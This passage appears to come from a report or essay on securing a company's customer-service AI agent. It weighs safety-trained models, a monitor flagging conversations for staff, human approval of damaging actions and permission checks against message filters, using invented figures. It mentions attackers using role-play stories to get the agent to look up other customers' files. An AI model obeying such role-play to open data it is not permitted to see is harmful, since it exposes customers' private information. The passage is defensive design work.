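For rules that no program can apply, such as a ban on threatening messages, the company depends on a model's judgement. The first defence is a safety-trained model. If the company can train its own model, examples like MD-Shield's are worth trying, provided it measures over-refusal. A monitor can pick out conversations for staff to read later, and a person can approve or reject the few actions that could do serious damage. I would not use a message filter to block messages automatically.

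The permission check also provides a better alarm than the filter. Honest customers will rarely cause the agent to try to open somebody else's file, except by mistyping a number. If 40 attackers and 60 honest customers trigger a denial among the 100,000 requests (again, invented figures), 40% of the alarms are real, compared with 4.5% for the filter, and staff could read all 100 of them.

The design becomes weaker if the company later opens the agent to its own employees. A real supervisor has permission to see every customer's address, so the check will approve a look-up whether it is for a complaint or a private grudge, with or without a role-play story. The company can limit these look-ups by requiring an open case for the customer, which a program can verify. A colleague who reviews the log would have to judge whether the supervisor opened that case honestly.
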